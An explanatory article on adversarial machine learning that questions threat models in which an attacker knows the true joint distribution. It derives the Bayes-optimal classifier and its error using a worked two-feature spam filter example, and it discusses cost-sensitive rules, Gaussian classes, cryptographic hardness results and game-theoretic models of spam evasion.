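# Attackers who know the true distribution of features and labels: why the assumption is unrealistic, and the Bayes-optimal classifier it would allow

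## What it means to know the joint distribution

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, as a spam filter does with email. Adversarial machine learning studies how attackers make classifiers fail or extract private information from them, and how to defend against these attacks. Work in this field starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In some threat models, the attacker knows the joint distribution, which is the exact probability of every combination of input and class in the population the inputs come from. An attacker with that knowledge could write down the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest error rate possible for any classifier using the same inputs. In practice, nobody knows the joint distribution, because attackers and defenders both see only a finite number of examples and have to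 guess at the rest.

### A spam filter with two features

A classifier takes a list of measurements of an input, called the feature vector x, and predicts the input's class, called the label y. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the idea with papayas, whose features are colour and softness and whose label is tasty or not tasty.

Suppose a spam filter checks only whether an email contains the word "invoice" and whether it contains a link. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the vector (0, 1) stands for an email that has a link but not the word. Four vectors and two labels make eight combinations. Let their true probabilities be these:

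| Contains "invoice" | Contains a link | Spam | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| yes | no | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| no | yes | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| yes | yes | 0.08 | 0.06 |

This table is the joint distribution, written P(x, y). Each entry is the probability that an email picked at random has a particular feature vector and label, and the entries sum to 1. For example, 24% of all mail is spam that has a link but not the word "invoice".

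The table factorises in two ways. One starts from the labels:

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(y) is the share of each class in all mail, and P(x | y) is the distribution of features within a class. The spam column adds up to 0.40. Dividing each entry by 0.40 gives the distribution of features within spam: 10% has neither feature, 10% only the word, 60% only a link and 20% both. For legitimate mail, which makes up the other 0.60, the figures in the same order are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%.

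The other factorisation starts from the inputs:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x) is the probability of a feature vector x regardless of its label, and P(y | x), the posterior, is the probability of label y given those features. Emails with a link but not the word "invoice" make up 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30 of the mail, and 0.24 / 0.30 = 80% of them are spam. The proportion of spam is 57% among emails with both features, 18% among those with only the word and 12% among those with neither. None of these is 0 or 100%, because emails with the same features can have different labels.

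The two forms contain the same information but suit different purposes. A classifier needs the posterior, which directly gives the best rule for the table. Attacks are easier to describe in the form that starts from the labels, which *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) adopts. A spammer changes P(y) by sending more mail and P(x | spam) by rewording it. If the volume of spam doubled with its wording unchanged, P(x | y) would stay the same, but the posterior for a link without "invoice" would rise from 80% to 89%.

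Knowing the distribution means holding such a table for every possible input, including inputs that nobody has yet seen. Two features need eight entries. Thirty yes/no features need about 2.1 billion, and a thousand need a number of entries that is itself 302 digits long. (For continuous measurements a density function takes the table's place.)

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats a distribution as a model of a population, used in place of a count of every member. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, argue that true data-generating distributions do not exist. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* makes this argument for social settings, where it recommends working with the relevant populations directly. The objection seems fair for email, since no fixed random mechanism produces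 messages, but it changes little about what the attacker would have to know. If the table describes the next million emails that a provider will receive, 0.24 means 240,000 of them. It is no more realistic for an attacker to know all eight counts in advance than to know eight probabilities.

### Training sets, training error and true error

A defender has only a training set, a finite list of labeled emails, instead of such a table. Learning theorists usually assume that these labeled emails are drawn independently from a single distribution, P(x, y). The learner sees the draws but is, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David put it, "blind to the underlying distribution".

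A training set might contain ten emails. Of the four with neither a link nor the word "invoice", three are legitimate and one is spam. The two with only the word are legitimate, the three with only a link are spam, and the one with both is legitimate. A simple learner gives each feature vector its most common label in the training set, so the resulting filter flags only emails that have a link and no "invoice".

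On the ten training emails, this filter makes one mistake, the spam with neither feature, so its training error is 10%. Its true error is the probability of a mistake on a new email from the population, which can be calculated from the table. The filter misses spam with probability 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.16 and flags legitimate mail with probability 0.06, so its true error is 22%. Emails with both features contribute the most to this error because most of them are spam, but the only one in the training set was legitimate.

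The gap between training error and true error can be far wider. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that memorises the training set, returning the recorded label for any papaya in it and "not tasty" for every other. Its training error is zero, but its true error is one half if half of all papayas are tasty and colour and softness vary continuously, so that no new papaya exactly matches an old one.

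Computing a classifier's true error exactly requires the table of joint probabilities. Anyone without the table has to estimate the error, often on labelled examples kept out of training, as Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) explain in their survey of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*.

### Evasion, poisoning and membership inference

An evasion attack alters an input to a deployed classifier so that the classifier mislabels it. For example, a spammer who needs to include a link can get the message past the filter above by adding the word "invoice".

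A poisoning attack alters or adds training data so that the learned classifier makes mistakes. Miller and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which the attacker sends ordinary-looking mail from a blacklisted address. The system labels the mail as spam because of the address, and the filter then learns from those wrong labels.

Membership inference tries to find out whether a particular record was in a classifier's training set, without changing the classifier. This can do harm. If the training set consists of the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease, membership reveals that a patient had the disease. The example comes from *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for survey papers in computer security) by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022).

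Evasion and poisoning change the data, so the original table no longer describes what the classifier receives. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) presents most attacks as modifications of the distribution during training or use. An attacker who "knows the distribution" therefore knows it as it was before the attack.

### Five things an attacker may know

Threat models can fail to distinguish between knowledge of five things: the family the distribution belongs to, samples from it, the actual training set, the deployed classifier, and the distribution itself.

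A family of distributions is a general shape with some numbers left unspecified. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the example of predicting the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Ring counts within each sex follow a skewed bell curve defined by three numbers, so the two curves and the proportion of males require seven numbers. Someone who knows only the family would still need all seven to know the distribution. The assumed family can also be wrong. Naive Bayes, a common choice for spam filters, treats features as independent within each class. In the table, 30% of spam contains "invoice" and 80% contains a link, so independence would put both in 24% of spam, but the true figure is 20%.

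Samples are much easier to get than the joint distribution itself, since a spammer, for example, can collect email. In their survey *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) sort the data an attacker might have into the training set, other examples from the same distribution, and examples from other distributions.

"Access to the distribution" can mean knowing the probabilities or merely being able to draw examples. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) assumes such access and notes that many attacks need it to train shadow models, which are classifiers the attacker builds to imitate the target. Training these models requires only examples drawn from the distribution. Salem and colleagues explain that most membership attacks assume data distributed similarly to the training data, and that the formal definition represents this by giving the attacker the distribution itself.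 This makes the formal attacker much stronger than the practical one it represents.

The training set is the most useful sample an attacker could have, since the classifier was trained on it, but having it is not the same as knowing the joint distribution. The ten emails above include no spam with both features, so an attacker who had only those emails might conclude that such spam doesn't exist.

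Researchers use three terms to describe how much an attacker knows about the deployed classifier. A white-box attacker knows the classifier completely, including its trained parameters. A black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as a network's architecture but not its parameters.

Definitions of white-box knowledge differ in whether they cover data as well as the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, includes the training data, so an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data counts as grey-box. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, adds "the distribution of training data" to the white-box list. Under that wording, every white-box attacker also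 knows the population distribution, which is far more than an attack needs if it only computes how the classifier's output responds to changes in the input. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, argues that the black-box and white-box labels merge separate dimensions, and it lists knowledge of the model and auxiliary data as separate items. Using "white-box" to mean complete knowledge of the classifier and nothing else avoids this confusion.

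An informed attacker knows the distribution itself, which in the spam example means all eight numbers. The usual lists of what an attacker might know leave this out; the data that Fenaux and Kerschbaum catalogue are all sets of examples.

### Knowing the classifier without the distribution, and the reverse

White-box access to a model does not give an attacker knowledge of the data distribution. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) studies evasion by an attacker with "perfect knowledge", who knows the features and the exact decision function but still lacks the training set. In *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025), the attacker tries to recover the training data from the model alone. This attacker can inspect every part of the model, as anyone can once a developer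 has published the code and the trained parameters, but knows nothing about the data distribution and has no samples from it.

In the spam example, the whole classifier is a single rule that flags an email if it has a link and doesn't contain "invoice". A spammer who knows this rule knows for certain that adding "invoice" to an email with a link will get it through. But the spammer can't work out the eight probabilities from the rule, because many other probability tables would lead to the same one.

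Research on membership inference offers the opposite case, an attacker who knows the distribution fully but may know nothing about the classifier's internals. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) set the problem up as a game. A challenger draws a training set from the distribution, trains a classifier on it, and flips a fair coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh draw from the population. The attacker gets the record, the size of the training set, the distribution and access to the classifier, and has to guess where the record came from. The membership attacks they analyse in this game need only black-box access to the classifier.

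They also prove that an attacker who knows the distribution but has no access to the classifier can't do better than guessing in this game. A record picked at random from a randomly drawn training set follows the same distribution as a fresh draw, so the attacker is right exactly half the time.

The same gap shows up in evasion. An informed attacker knows that 57% of emails with both features are spam, but whether the filter flags them depends on which ten emails it learned from. If the one training email with both features had been spam, the same learner would have flagged every email with a link, and adding "invoice" would not have helped the spammer. The attacker cannot tell from the table which of the two filters is running. They could find out by sending a test email, but that is black-box access, which is a separate assumption. If the defender is known to have deployed the best possible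 rule for the table, however, an informed attacker could derive that rule too.

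## The Bayes-optimal classifier

Anyone who has the spam table can find the best filter by checking, for each feature vector, whether most emails with those features are spam. Spam makes up 80% of emails with a link but no "invoice" and 57% of emails with both, so the best filter flags every email with a link, whether or not it contains "invoice", and lets the rest through. This filter misclassifies 20% of all mail, and no filter that uses only these two features can do better.

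This filter is the Bayes-optimal classifier for the table, and 20% is the Bayes error. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* builds the same kind of rule for abalones by counting the males and females at each number of rings and predicting the more numerous sex. The rule predicts male for up to 8 rings and female for 9 or more. Although it is optimal, it still makes many mistakes because the two counts are close at most ring numbers.

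### Why no classifier does better

Take any classifier g and one feature vector x. The classifier gives x a single label, g(x), and is right exactly when that is the true label. Its chance of a mistake at x is therefore 1 minus the posterior of the label it chose:

P(mistake | x) = 1 − P(g(x) | x)

A lecture note, *Proof that the Bayes Decision Rule is Optimal*, starts from this identity. Averaging over all inputs gives the classifier's true error:

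error(g) = Σ P(x) [1 − P(g(x) | x)]

The sum runs over every x (for continuous features it becomes an integral). Nothing ties the label at one x to the label at another, so minimising each term separately minimises the whole sum. A term is smallest when g(x) is the label with the largest posterior. That completes the proof, and it gives both the classifier and its error:

g\*(x) = the label y with the largest P(y | x)

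Bayes error = E[1 − max P(y | x)]

Here E is the average over inputs drawn from P(x), and the maximum is over labels. For the spam table, the formula equals the sum of the smaller entries in each row, which is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.20.

The argument works for any number of labels. If three labels have posteriors of 40%, 35% and 25% at some x, g\* picks the first and is wrong there 60% of the time, while picking the second or third would be wrong 65% or 75% of the time. Choosing at random can't do better, because a randomised rule's error at x is an average of the errors of the labels it picks from, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. If two labels tie for the highest posterior, either choice is optimal, so a distribution can have several Bayes-optimal classifiers.

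With two labels, a little more algebra shows how much a worse classifier loses. Write η(x) for the posterior of spam. Flagging x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and letting it through is wrong with probability η(x). These differ by |2η(x) − 1|, so

error(g) − Bayes error = Σ P(x) |2η(x) − 1|, summed over the x where g and g\* disagree.

No term in the sum is negative, which proves the two-class case a second time. The filter trained on ten emails disagrees with g\* only about emails with both features. These are 14% of the mail, and 8 in 14 of them are spam, so the excess error is 0.14 × (16/14 − 1) = 0.02. This is the whole gap between the filter's 22% error and the Bayes error of 20%. Disagreeing with g\* about an input adds little error if the input is rare or if its two labels are almost equally likely.

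The rule also contains much less information than the distribution, because it depends only on which label is more likely at each x. If 95% of the emails with both features were spam instead of 57%, g\* would be the same, although its error would be lower. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* observes that infinitely many functions lead to the same predictor, so finding the best predictor doesn't require the exact densities. An attacker who only wants to know what the best classifier does therefore needs much less than the eight probabilities, though anyone working from samples still has to estimate which label is more likely at each x.

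### Likelihood ratios, and where the rule came from

Bayes' theorem turns the comparison of posteriors into a comparison of how often each class produces x. The best filter flags x when

P(x | spam) / P(x | legitimate) > P(legitimate) / P(spam)

The left side is the likelihood ratio. In the table it is 0.2 for emails with neither feature, 0.33 for those with only "invoice", 6 for those with only a link and 2 for those with both. The right side is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, so the filter again flags every email with a link. This form is useful when the volume of spam changes but its wording doesn't, because only the right side changes. If spam fell to 30% of all mail, the right side would rise to 2.33, and the best filter would let through emails with both features.

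Before machine learning existed, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all tests with a given rate of false alarms, thresholding the likelihood ratio catches the most true cases. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) restates the result for two fully specified distributions and notes that optimal testing is subtler when a hypothesis covers a family of distributions. According to the historical notes in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Abraham Wald introduced the general method of minimising expected loss in 1939, and it came into wide use during the Second World War for interpreting noisy radar signals.

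Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, applied the theory to machines that read printed characters. Chow's machine could also reject a character instead of guessing, and the aim was then to minimize error for a given rejection rate. On the spam table, the first emails to reject are those with both features, because their labels are the least certain. A filter that passes this 14% of the mail to a person misclassifies 16% of the rest. Highleyman (1962), in *Linear Decision Functions, with Application to Pattern Recognition*, credited Chow with the general solution and then looked for the best linear approximation to it.

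### When one mistake costs more than another

The rule so far weights every mistake equally, but losing a real invoice is usually worse than seeing one more piece of spam. Suppose a missed spam email has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss of 3. Flagging x then has an expected loss of 3(1 − η(x)), and letting it through has an expected loss of η(x). Flagging has the lower expected loss only if η(x) is above 0.75, and only emails with a link and no "invoice" pass that threshold.

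| Filter | Missed spam | False alarms | Error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every email with a link | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Flag only links without "invoice" | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Flag nothing | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At these costs, the filter with the lowest error rate is worse than no filter. The filter that the learner got from its ten emails has the lowest cost, but only by luck.

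More generally, if a false alarm is c times as bad as a missed spam, the threshold is c / (c + 1). The best filter flags every message with a link when c is below 4/3, only those without "invoice" when c is between 4/3 and 4, and nothing when c is above 4. So an attacker who knows the true distribution and knows that the defender uses the best possible rule still needs a rough idea of how the defender weighs the two errors. A spammer who assumed the defender weighs them equally would expect adding "invoice" to a message with a link to achieve nothing, but if the defender treats a false alarm as three times as bad, adding the word gets the message through.

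The general rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is to predict the label with the lowest expected cost, which can be the less probable label. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, loses the full amount of a fraudulent payment it approves, and earns 2% of a legitimate payment it approves. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 3.8%, but a $10 payment only if it exceeds about 40%.

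With two labels, the four costs affect decisions only through the single threshold they produce. Multiplying all of them by the same positive factor, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision. The costs must be measured from the same baseline, which Elkan shows is easy to get wrong. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. Its designers counted a missed profit as a loss, even though a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash either way.

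### Error that only better features can remove

Of every 100 emails, 14 have both features, and of those 8 are spam and 6 are legitimate. The filter can't distinguish these 14 emails from one another, so it gets at least 6 of them wrong on average, no matter how much data its designers collect or how good their learning method is. The rest of the Bayes error also comes from emails that have different labels but are identical in everything the filter measures.

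A feature that distinguishes such emails does reduce the error. Suppose the filter could also check whether the sender is in the recipient's address book, which is true for 5 of the 6 legitimate emails and 1 of the 8 spam emails. The best rule then flags the emails from unknown senders and passes the others, reducing the mistakes among these 14 emails from 6 to 2. The total error drops from 20% to 16%, even if the new feature is useless for all other mail.

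An extra feature can never raise the Bayes error, because a classifier can ignore it, but it may not lower the error either. For example, a filter that checked only for links would also reach an error of 20%, so adding the word "invoice" doesn't help. The word does help when a false alarm is weighted three times as heavily as a missed spam email. Only 73% of emails with links are spam, which is below the threshold of 75%, so the best filter without the word would flag nothing. Its expected loss would be 0.40, compared with 0.34 for the best filter that uses the word.

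The Bayes error therefore depends on the features, and "the Bayes error of spam filtering" means little unless the filter's features are specified. A person who reads the messages could easily be wrong less than 20% of the time without contradicting the theorem, because the messages contain far more information than two yes/no answers.

### Two Gaussian classes

With continuous features, the rule can't be written as a table, but for some distributions it is still a short formula. The standard example, also used in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022), has two classes labelled +1 and −1. Each input is a list of p numbers. Inputs in class +1 scatter around a point μ and inputs in class −1 around the opposite point −μ, with independent normal noise of variance σ² in every coordinate. Suppose the two classes are equally common.

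The density of each class falls off with the squared distance from its centre, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

(|x + μ|² − |x − μ|²) / 2σ² = 2 μ·x / σ²

where μ·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The logarithm is positive exactly when μ·x is, so the Bayes-optimal classifier is the sign of μ·x. Geometrically, it assigns each input to the nearer centre. When the classes are balanced, neither σ nor the length of μ affects the rule, so someone who knows only the direction of μ already has the best classifier.

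The error takes one more step. For an input from class +1, μ·x follows a normal distribution with mean |μ|² and standard deviation σ|μ|. The classifier is wrong when μ·x falls below zero, which is |μ|/σ standard deviations below the mean. Class −1 is the mirror image, so

Bayes error = Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With |μ| = 2 and σ = 1, this is Φ(−2), or about 2.3%.

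The number of coordinates doesn't appear in the formula. If an input had 10,000 coordinates, each with a mean of 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, |μ| would still be 2. A classifier that used a single coordinate would be wrong 49.2% of the time, while one that weighted all 10,000 correctly would be wrong 2.3% of the time.

If the classes are not equally common, the boundary moves towards the rarer one. When class +1 has share π, the rule becomes μ·x > (σ²/2) ln((1 − π)/π). With |μ| = 2, σ = 1 and only 10% of inputs in class +1, the cut-off for μ·x is about 1.10. The total error falls to 1.2%, but the classifier now misses 7.3% of the rare class. Dobriban and colleagues point out that these calculations treat each x separately, which no longer works once an attacker can move inputs.

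### Naive Bayes and Bayesian learning are different things

Three ideas in this area carry Bayes's name, and only the Bayes-optimal classifier refers to the true distribution.

Because naive Bayes treats features as independent within each class, it needs only the overall frequency of each feature in spam and in legitimate mail. That makes it cheap, but its posteriors can be wrong even when those frequencies are exactly right. On the spam table they come out as follows:

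| Features | True posterior of spam | Naive Bayes posterior |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 12% | 16% |
| only "invoice" | 18% | 11% |
| only a link | 80% | 76% |
| both | 57% | 67% |

Every posterior is off, yet each is on the correct side of 50%, so naive Bayes gives the same labels as g\* and reaches the same 20% error. The differences start to matter when costs move the threshold. If a false alarm cost 3.5 times as much as a missed spam, the threshold would be 78%, and naive Bayes would flag nothing where the best filter still flags links without "invoice". Elkan reports that naive Bayes posteriors are usually too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank inputs correctly, and recommends choosing the threshold by experiment. (The ranking isn't guaranteed. In the table, naive Bayes reverses the first two rows.)

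In other cases naive Bayes fails completely. Suppose half of all mail is spam, every spam email has exactly one of the two features, and every legitimate email has both or neither, with each possibility equally likely. Each feature then appears in half of each class, so naive Bayes gives every email a 50% chance of being spam. The Bayes-optimal classifier for this distribution never makes a mistake.

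Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a set of beliefs about which distributions are plausible, and updates it on the training data. Suppose a learner begins by treating every possible share of spam among emails with both features as equally likely. After seeing one such email, which was legitimate, it puts the chance that the next one is spam at one third, and labels it legitimate. That is the best decision under its prior and its data. Under the true table it is the wrong one. (Some textbooks add to the confusion by using "Bayes optimal classifier" for the best prediction under an assumed prior.)

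### Knowing the distribution without being able to use it

The textbook chapter *Bayesian decision theory* begins by assuming that all the relevant probability values are known. With four feature vectors, knowing the distribution means knowing those values. But with long inputs, an attacker could know the distribution from a short description that determines every probability, yet have no practical way to calculate any of them.

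Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) give a clear example in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from a uniformly random one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Let one class consist of uniformly random 256-bit strings, and the other of the outputs of a published generator run on random 128-bit seeds. Half of the inputs come from each class.

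One nearly perfect classifier labels a string "generated" if some seed produces it and "noise" otherwise. It labels every generated string correctly and mislabels noise only when a random string matches one of the generator's outputs. There are at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among 2²⁵⁶ strings, so this happens with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The Bayes error is therefore below 10⁻³⁸.

The obvious way to run this classifier is to try every seed, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second. If the generator is secure, every efficient classifier is right only slightly more than half the time, even though the Bayes error is almost zero, because the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out a classifier that is both fast and accurate. This result assumes that secure generators exist.

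An attacker who has the generator's code knows the joint distribution exactly, in the sense that the code fixes the probability of every string. They can also produce as many labelled examples as they want, but they can't compute the posterior over labels for a given string, which the Bayes-optimal rule requires. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, likewise define sampling from a distribution and computing its probabilities as separate abilities.

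A second construction by Bubeck and colleagues shows the difference more clearly. It uses a generator based on a number N, the product of two large primes. Inputs in one class consist of a seed followed by bits that the generator derives from it by repeatedly taking square roots modulo N, and inputs in the other class are random bits. Someone who knows the two primes can redo the square roots and classify almost perfectly, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, someone who knows only N can do little better than guess, even though the seed is visible. Both people nevertheless have a complete description of the same distribution, because N has only one factorisation.

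In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) asked why small, deliberate changes to an input fool all known classifiers. They listed four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm. To support the third, they constructed a task where a modest number of examples is enough in principle to find a robust classifier, but a broad class of learning algorithms would need exponentially many steps to do so. The generator example adds a fifth possibility, that someone already has a robust classifier but it takes too long to run.

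Degwekar and colleagues show that this can happen even when classifying unaltered inputs is trivial. In their construction, the first bit of every input is the label. The rest is a random string and one extra bit, both protected by an error-correcting code. In one class, the extra bit is a function of the string that no efficient program can predict, and in the other class it is the opposite bit. A classifier that reads the first bit is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can erase that bit. Classifying the input then requires computing the function, which is possible with unlimited computing power but not with any efficient program.

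It is less clear how often such gaps occur outside constructions of this kind. Degwekar and colleagues also use a converse: if two distributions are easy to sample from and almost completely different, yet no efficient program can tell them apart, then they yield a one-way function, a basic ingredient of cryptography that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classes turned out to contain one. This is a judgement about natural data, not a theorem, and they add that their strict definition of hardness weakens the converse. The judgement seems reasonable for photographs. For a spam filter with a handful of features, the problem doesn't arise, since the whole rule fits in a small table. The judgement is less reassuring for a filter that must tell encrypted attachments from random bytes, because good encryption is designed to make the two indistinguishable.

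## Three views on granting the attacker the distribution

Researchers disagree about whether a threat model should include an attacker who knows the true distribution. Some reject the assumption as unrealistic. Others accept it as a worst case, since a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against one who knows less. A third group tries to model what attackers could plausibly know, such as a sample of similar data or a rough idea of the defender's priorities.

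### A game that needs every probability

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Emails and their labels come from the joint distribution. The adversary may change the features of a spam email from x to A(x), at a cost, but can't touch legitimate mail. The classifier sees only the altered version and has to label it. The adversary tries to maximise

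Σ P(x, y) [gain(C(A(x)), y) − cost(x, A(x))]

where C is the classifier's rule, the sum runs over all feature vectors and labels, and the gain is positive when spam gets through. The classifier maximises a similar sum with gains of its own. Every term in both sums contains P(x, y).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if each change either costs one unit or is impossible. For example, suppose that for the filter with two features, a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed spam email. Spammers can add the word "invoice" at a cost of 1 but must keep their links, and getting an email delivered instead of flagged is worth 2 to them. On unaltered mail, the best filter flags only emails with a link and no "invoice". Spammers respond by adding the word to all such emails. The filter then does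 better to flag emails with both features, so the spammers stop adding the word, and the original filter is best again.

The equilibrium is a mixture in which spammers add the word to a quarter of their link-only spam, and the filter flags half of all link-only emails at random and lets everything else through. The quarter comes from the probability table. It leaves link-only spam at 0.18 of all mail, which balances three times the 0.06 that is legitimate link-only mail. If that legitimate share were 0.07 instead, the right proportion would be an eighth, so a small error in one probability would halve the answer.

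Dalvi and colleagues write that finding the equilibrium "requires complete and perfect knowledge of the probabilities of all the instances", and that neither player will have it in practice. They saw another obstacle in the number of possible filters, which is 2 to the power 2ⁿ for n yes/no features. Two features allow 16 filters, while ten allow a number with 309 digits. They also thought it highly unrealistic to assume, as equilibrium strategies do, that the opponent plays perfectly.

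So they replaced the equilibrium with a sequence of moves. The classifier learns naive Bayes from unaltered mail, the adversary finds the best attack on that model, and the classifier then adapts to the attack. Naive Bayes adds up each feature's contribution to the log-odds of spam, so the adversary looks for the easiest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. With the feature frequencies in the table, a link-only email has log-odds of 1.13, and adding "invoice" lowers that to 0.69. The email is still caught if both kinds of mistake count equally, because the threshold is then 0. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed spam, the threshold is 1.10 and the email gets through.

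This adversary uses the frequencies the classifier has learned, correct or not, so it doesn't need the true ones. It is instead assumed to know the classifier completely. Dalvi and colleagues also let each player know the other's gains and costs. They defended this as standard in game theory and thought real opponents could roughly guess these values.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) calls it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. Its objection is not about knowledge of the distribution. The paper's attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes, and learns more about the filter by sending test messages. To find a feature that matters, the attacker changes the flagged message into the other one, one feature at a time. The filter's answer must flip at some step, and the feature changed at that step affects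 the answer. This takes at most as many test messages as there are features.

Lowd and Meek proved that, for linear classifiers with continuous features, an attacker can find an evading message whose cost is as close to the minimum as they like, using a number of queries that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With yes/no features and the same cost for every change, the attacker can get within twice the minimum cost, even though it can be computationally infeasible to work out whether a given feature ever matters. The problem doesn't involve a distribution, which gives people who think the informed attacker unrealistic a further reason to do without one. However, Lowd and Meek's attacker is also idealised, since they assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them.

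### Solving the learner's own problem

*Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) explains more precisely why the assumption is unrealistic. Much work on poisoning assumes that the attacker can see the training set or knows the distribution it was drawn from. Seeing the training set requires inside access, and to know the distribution, an attacker would have "to solve the same estimation problem the learner faces".

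This makes it hard to justify pairing an attacker who knows the distribution with a defender who doesn't. Defenders train classifiers because they don't know the posterior. If the available data were enough to work it out, they would deploy the Bayes-optimal classifier. A threat model in which the attacker knows all eight numbers in the spam table, while the defender has only ten emails, needs an explanation of how the attacker learned so much more.

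An attacker can sometimes know part of the distribution. A spammer who writes and sends most of the spam in circulation knows how its features are distributed. But the Bayes-optimal classifier also depends on how features are distributed in legitimate mail, and the provider that delivers everyone's mail is much better placed to estimate that.

Beatson and colleagues instead study a "blind attacker", who knows only which family the distribution belongs to and injects fake examples without seeing any real ones. In one of their cases, the attacker is a person protecting their privacy by feeding false data to an online service so that it can't infer their income or medical history. They prove that even blind attackers can limit how well any learner does. The term "informed attacker" also comes from their paper, which sketches that case and leaves it to future work.

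Assuming that an attacker knows too much can also mislead designers. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, warn that a model with an unrealistically knowledgeable adversary may be "overly pessimistic". Their example is an omnipotent adversary who knows the algorithm, the features and the training data, and can therefore reconstruct the classifier exactly and design the best attack on it. An attacker who knows the distribution doesn't necessarily have the training data, but the warning applies to that attacker too. A designer who believes the pessimistic analysis might give up accuracy to stop an attack that nobody can carry out, or abandon a filter that no real spammer could beat.

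They do accept some generous assumptions, however. They usually let the attacker know the learning algorithm and, in many cases, partial or complete information about the training set, "such as its distribution". The strongest attacker in their work on network monitoring knows the traffic on every link, including all future traffic. They call such knowledge impossible to achieve, but study this attacker to find the most damage this kind of attack could do.

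### Granting the distribution as a worst case

People who grant the distribution mostly do so for that reason. A spammer who has a thousand sample emails and the full probability table can use any strategy available to a spammer who has only the emails, by ignoring the table. More knowledge therefore never lowers the greatest damage an attacker can do, provided the attacker's capabilities stay the same. If someone proves that a defence limits the damage from an informed attacker, the limit also covers less knowledgeable attackers, and nobody has to guess how many emails a spammer has collected.

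Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, give the same justification for testing classifiers against attackers with perfect knowledge of the system. They write that such tests give empirical upper bounds on how far performance can fall. That claim seems slightly too strong, because an experiment measures only the damage from the attack that the experimenter ran, and a better attack may exist. A filter that fails against an informed attacker may also still withstand every attacker it will ever meet, which was Huang and colleagues' concern.

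Differential privacy is the clearest example of a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. Suppose a clinic asks patients whether they have an infection, and each patient's phone sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. An infected patient's phone is three times as likely to send "yes" as a healthy patient's. By Bayes' theorem, a "yes" multiplies the odds of infection by 3, and a "no" divides them by 3.

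An attacker who knows only that 1% of patients are infected would raise their estimate for a patient from 1% to about 3% on seeing a "yes". An attacker who knows the joint distribution might tell from the patient's other features that the chance is 50%, and would raise it to 75%. Knowing the distribution changes the attacker's starting estimate, but a "yes" still multiplies the odds by 3, because that factor comes from the random choice in the phone.

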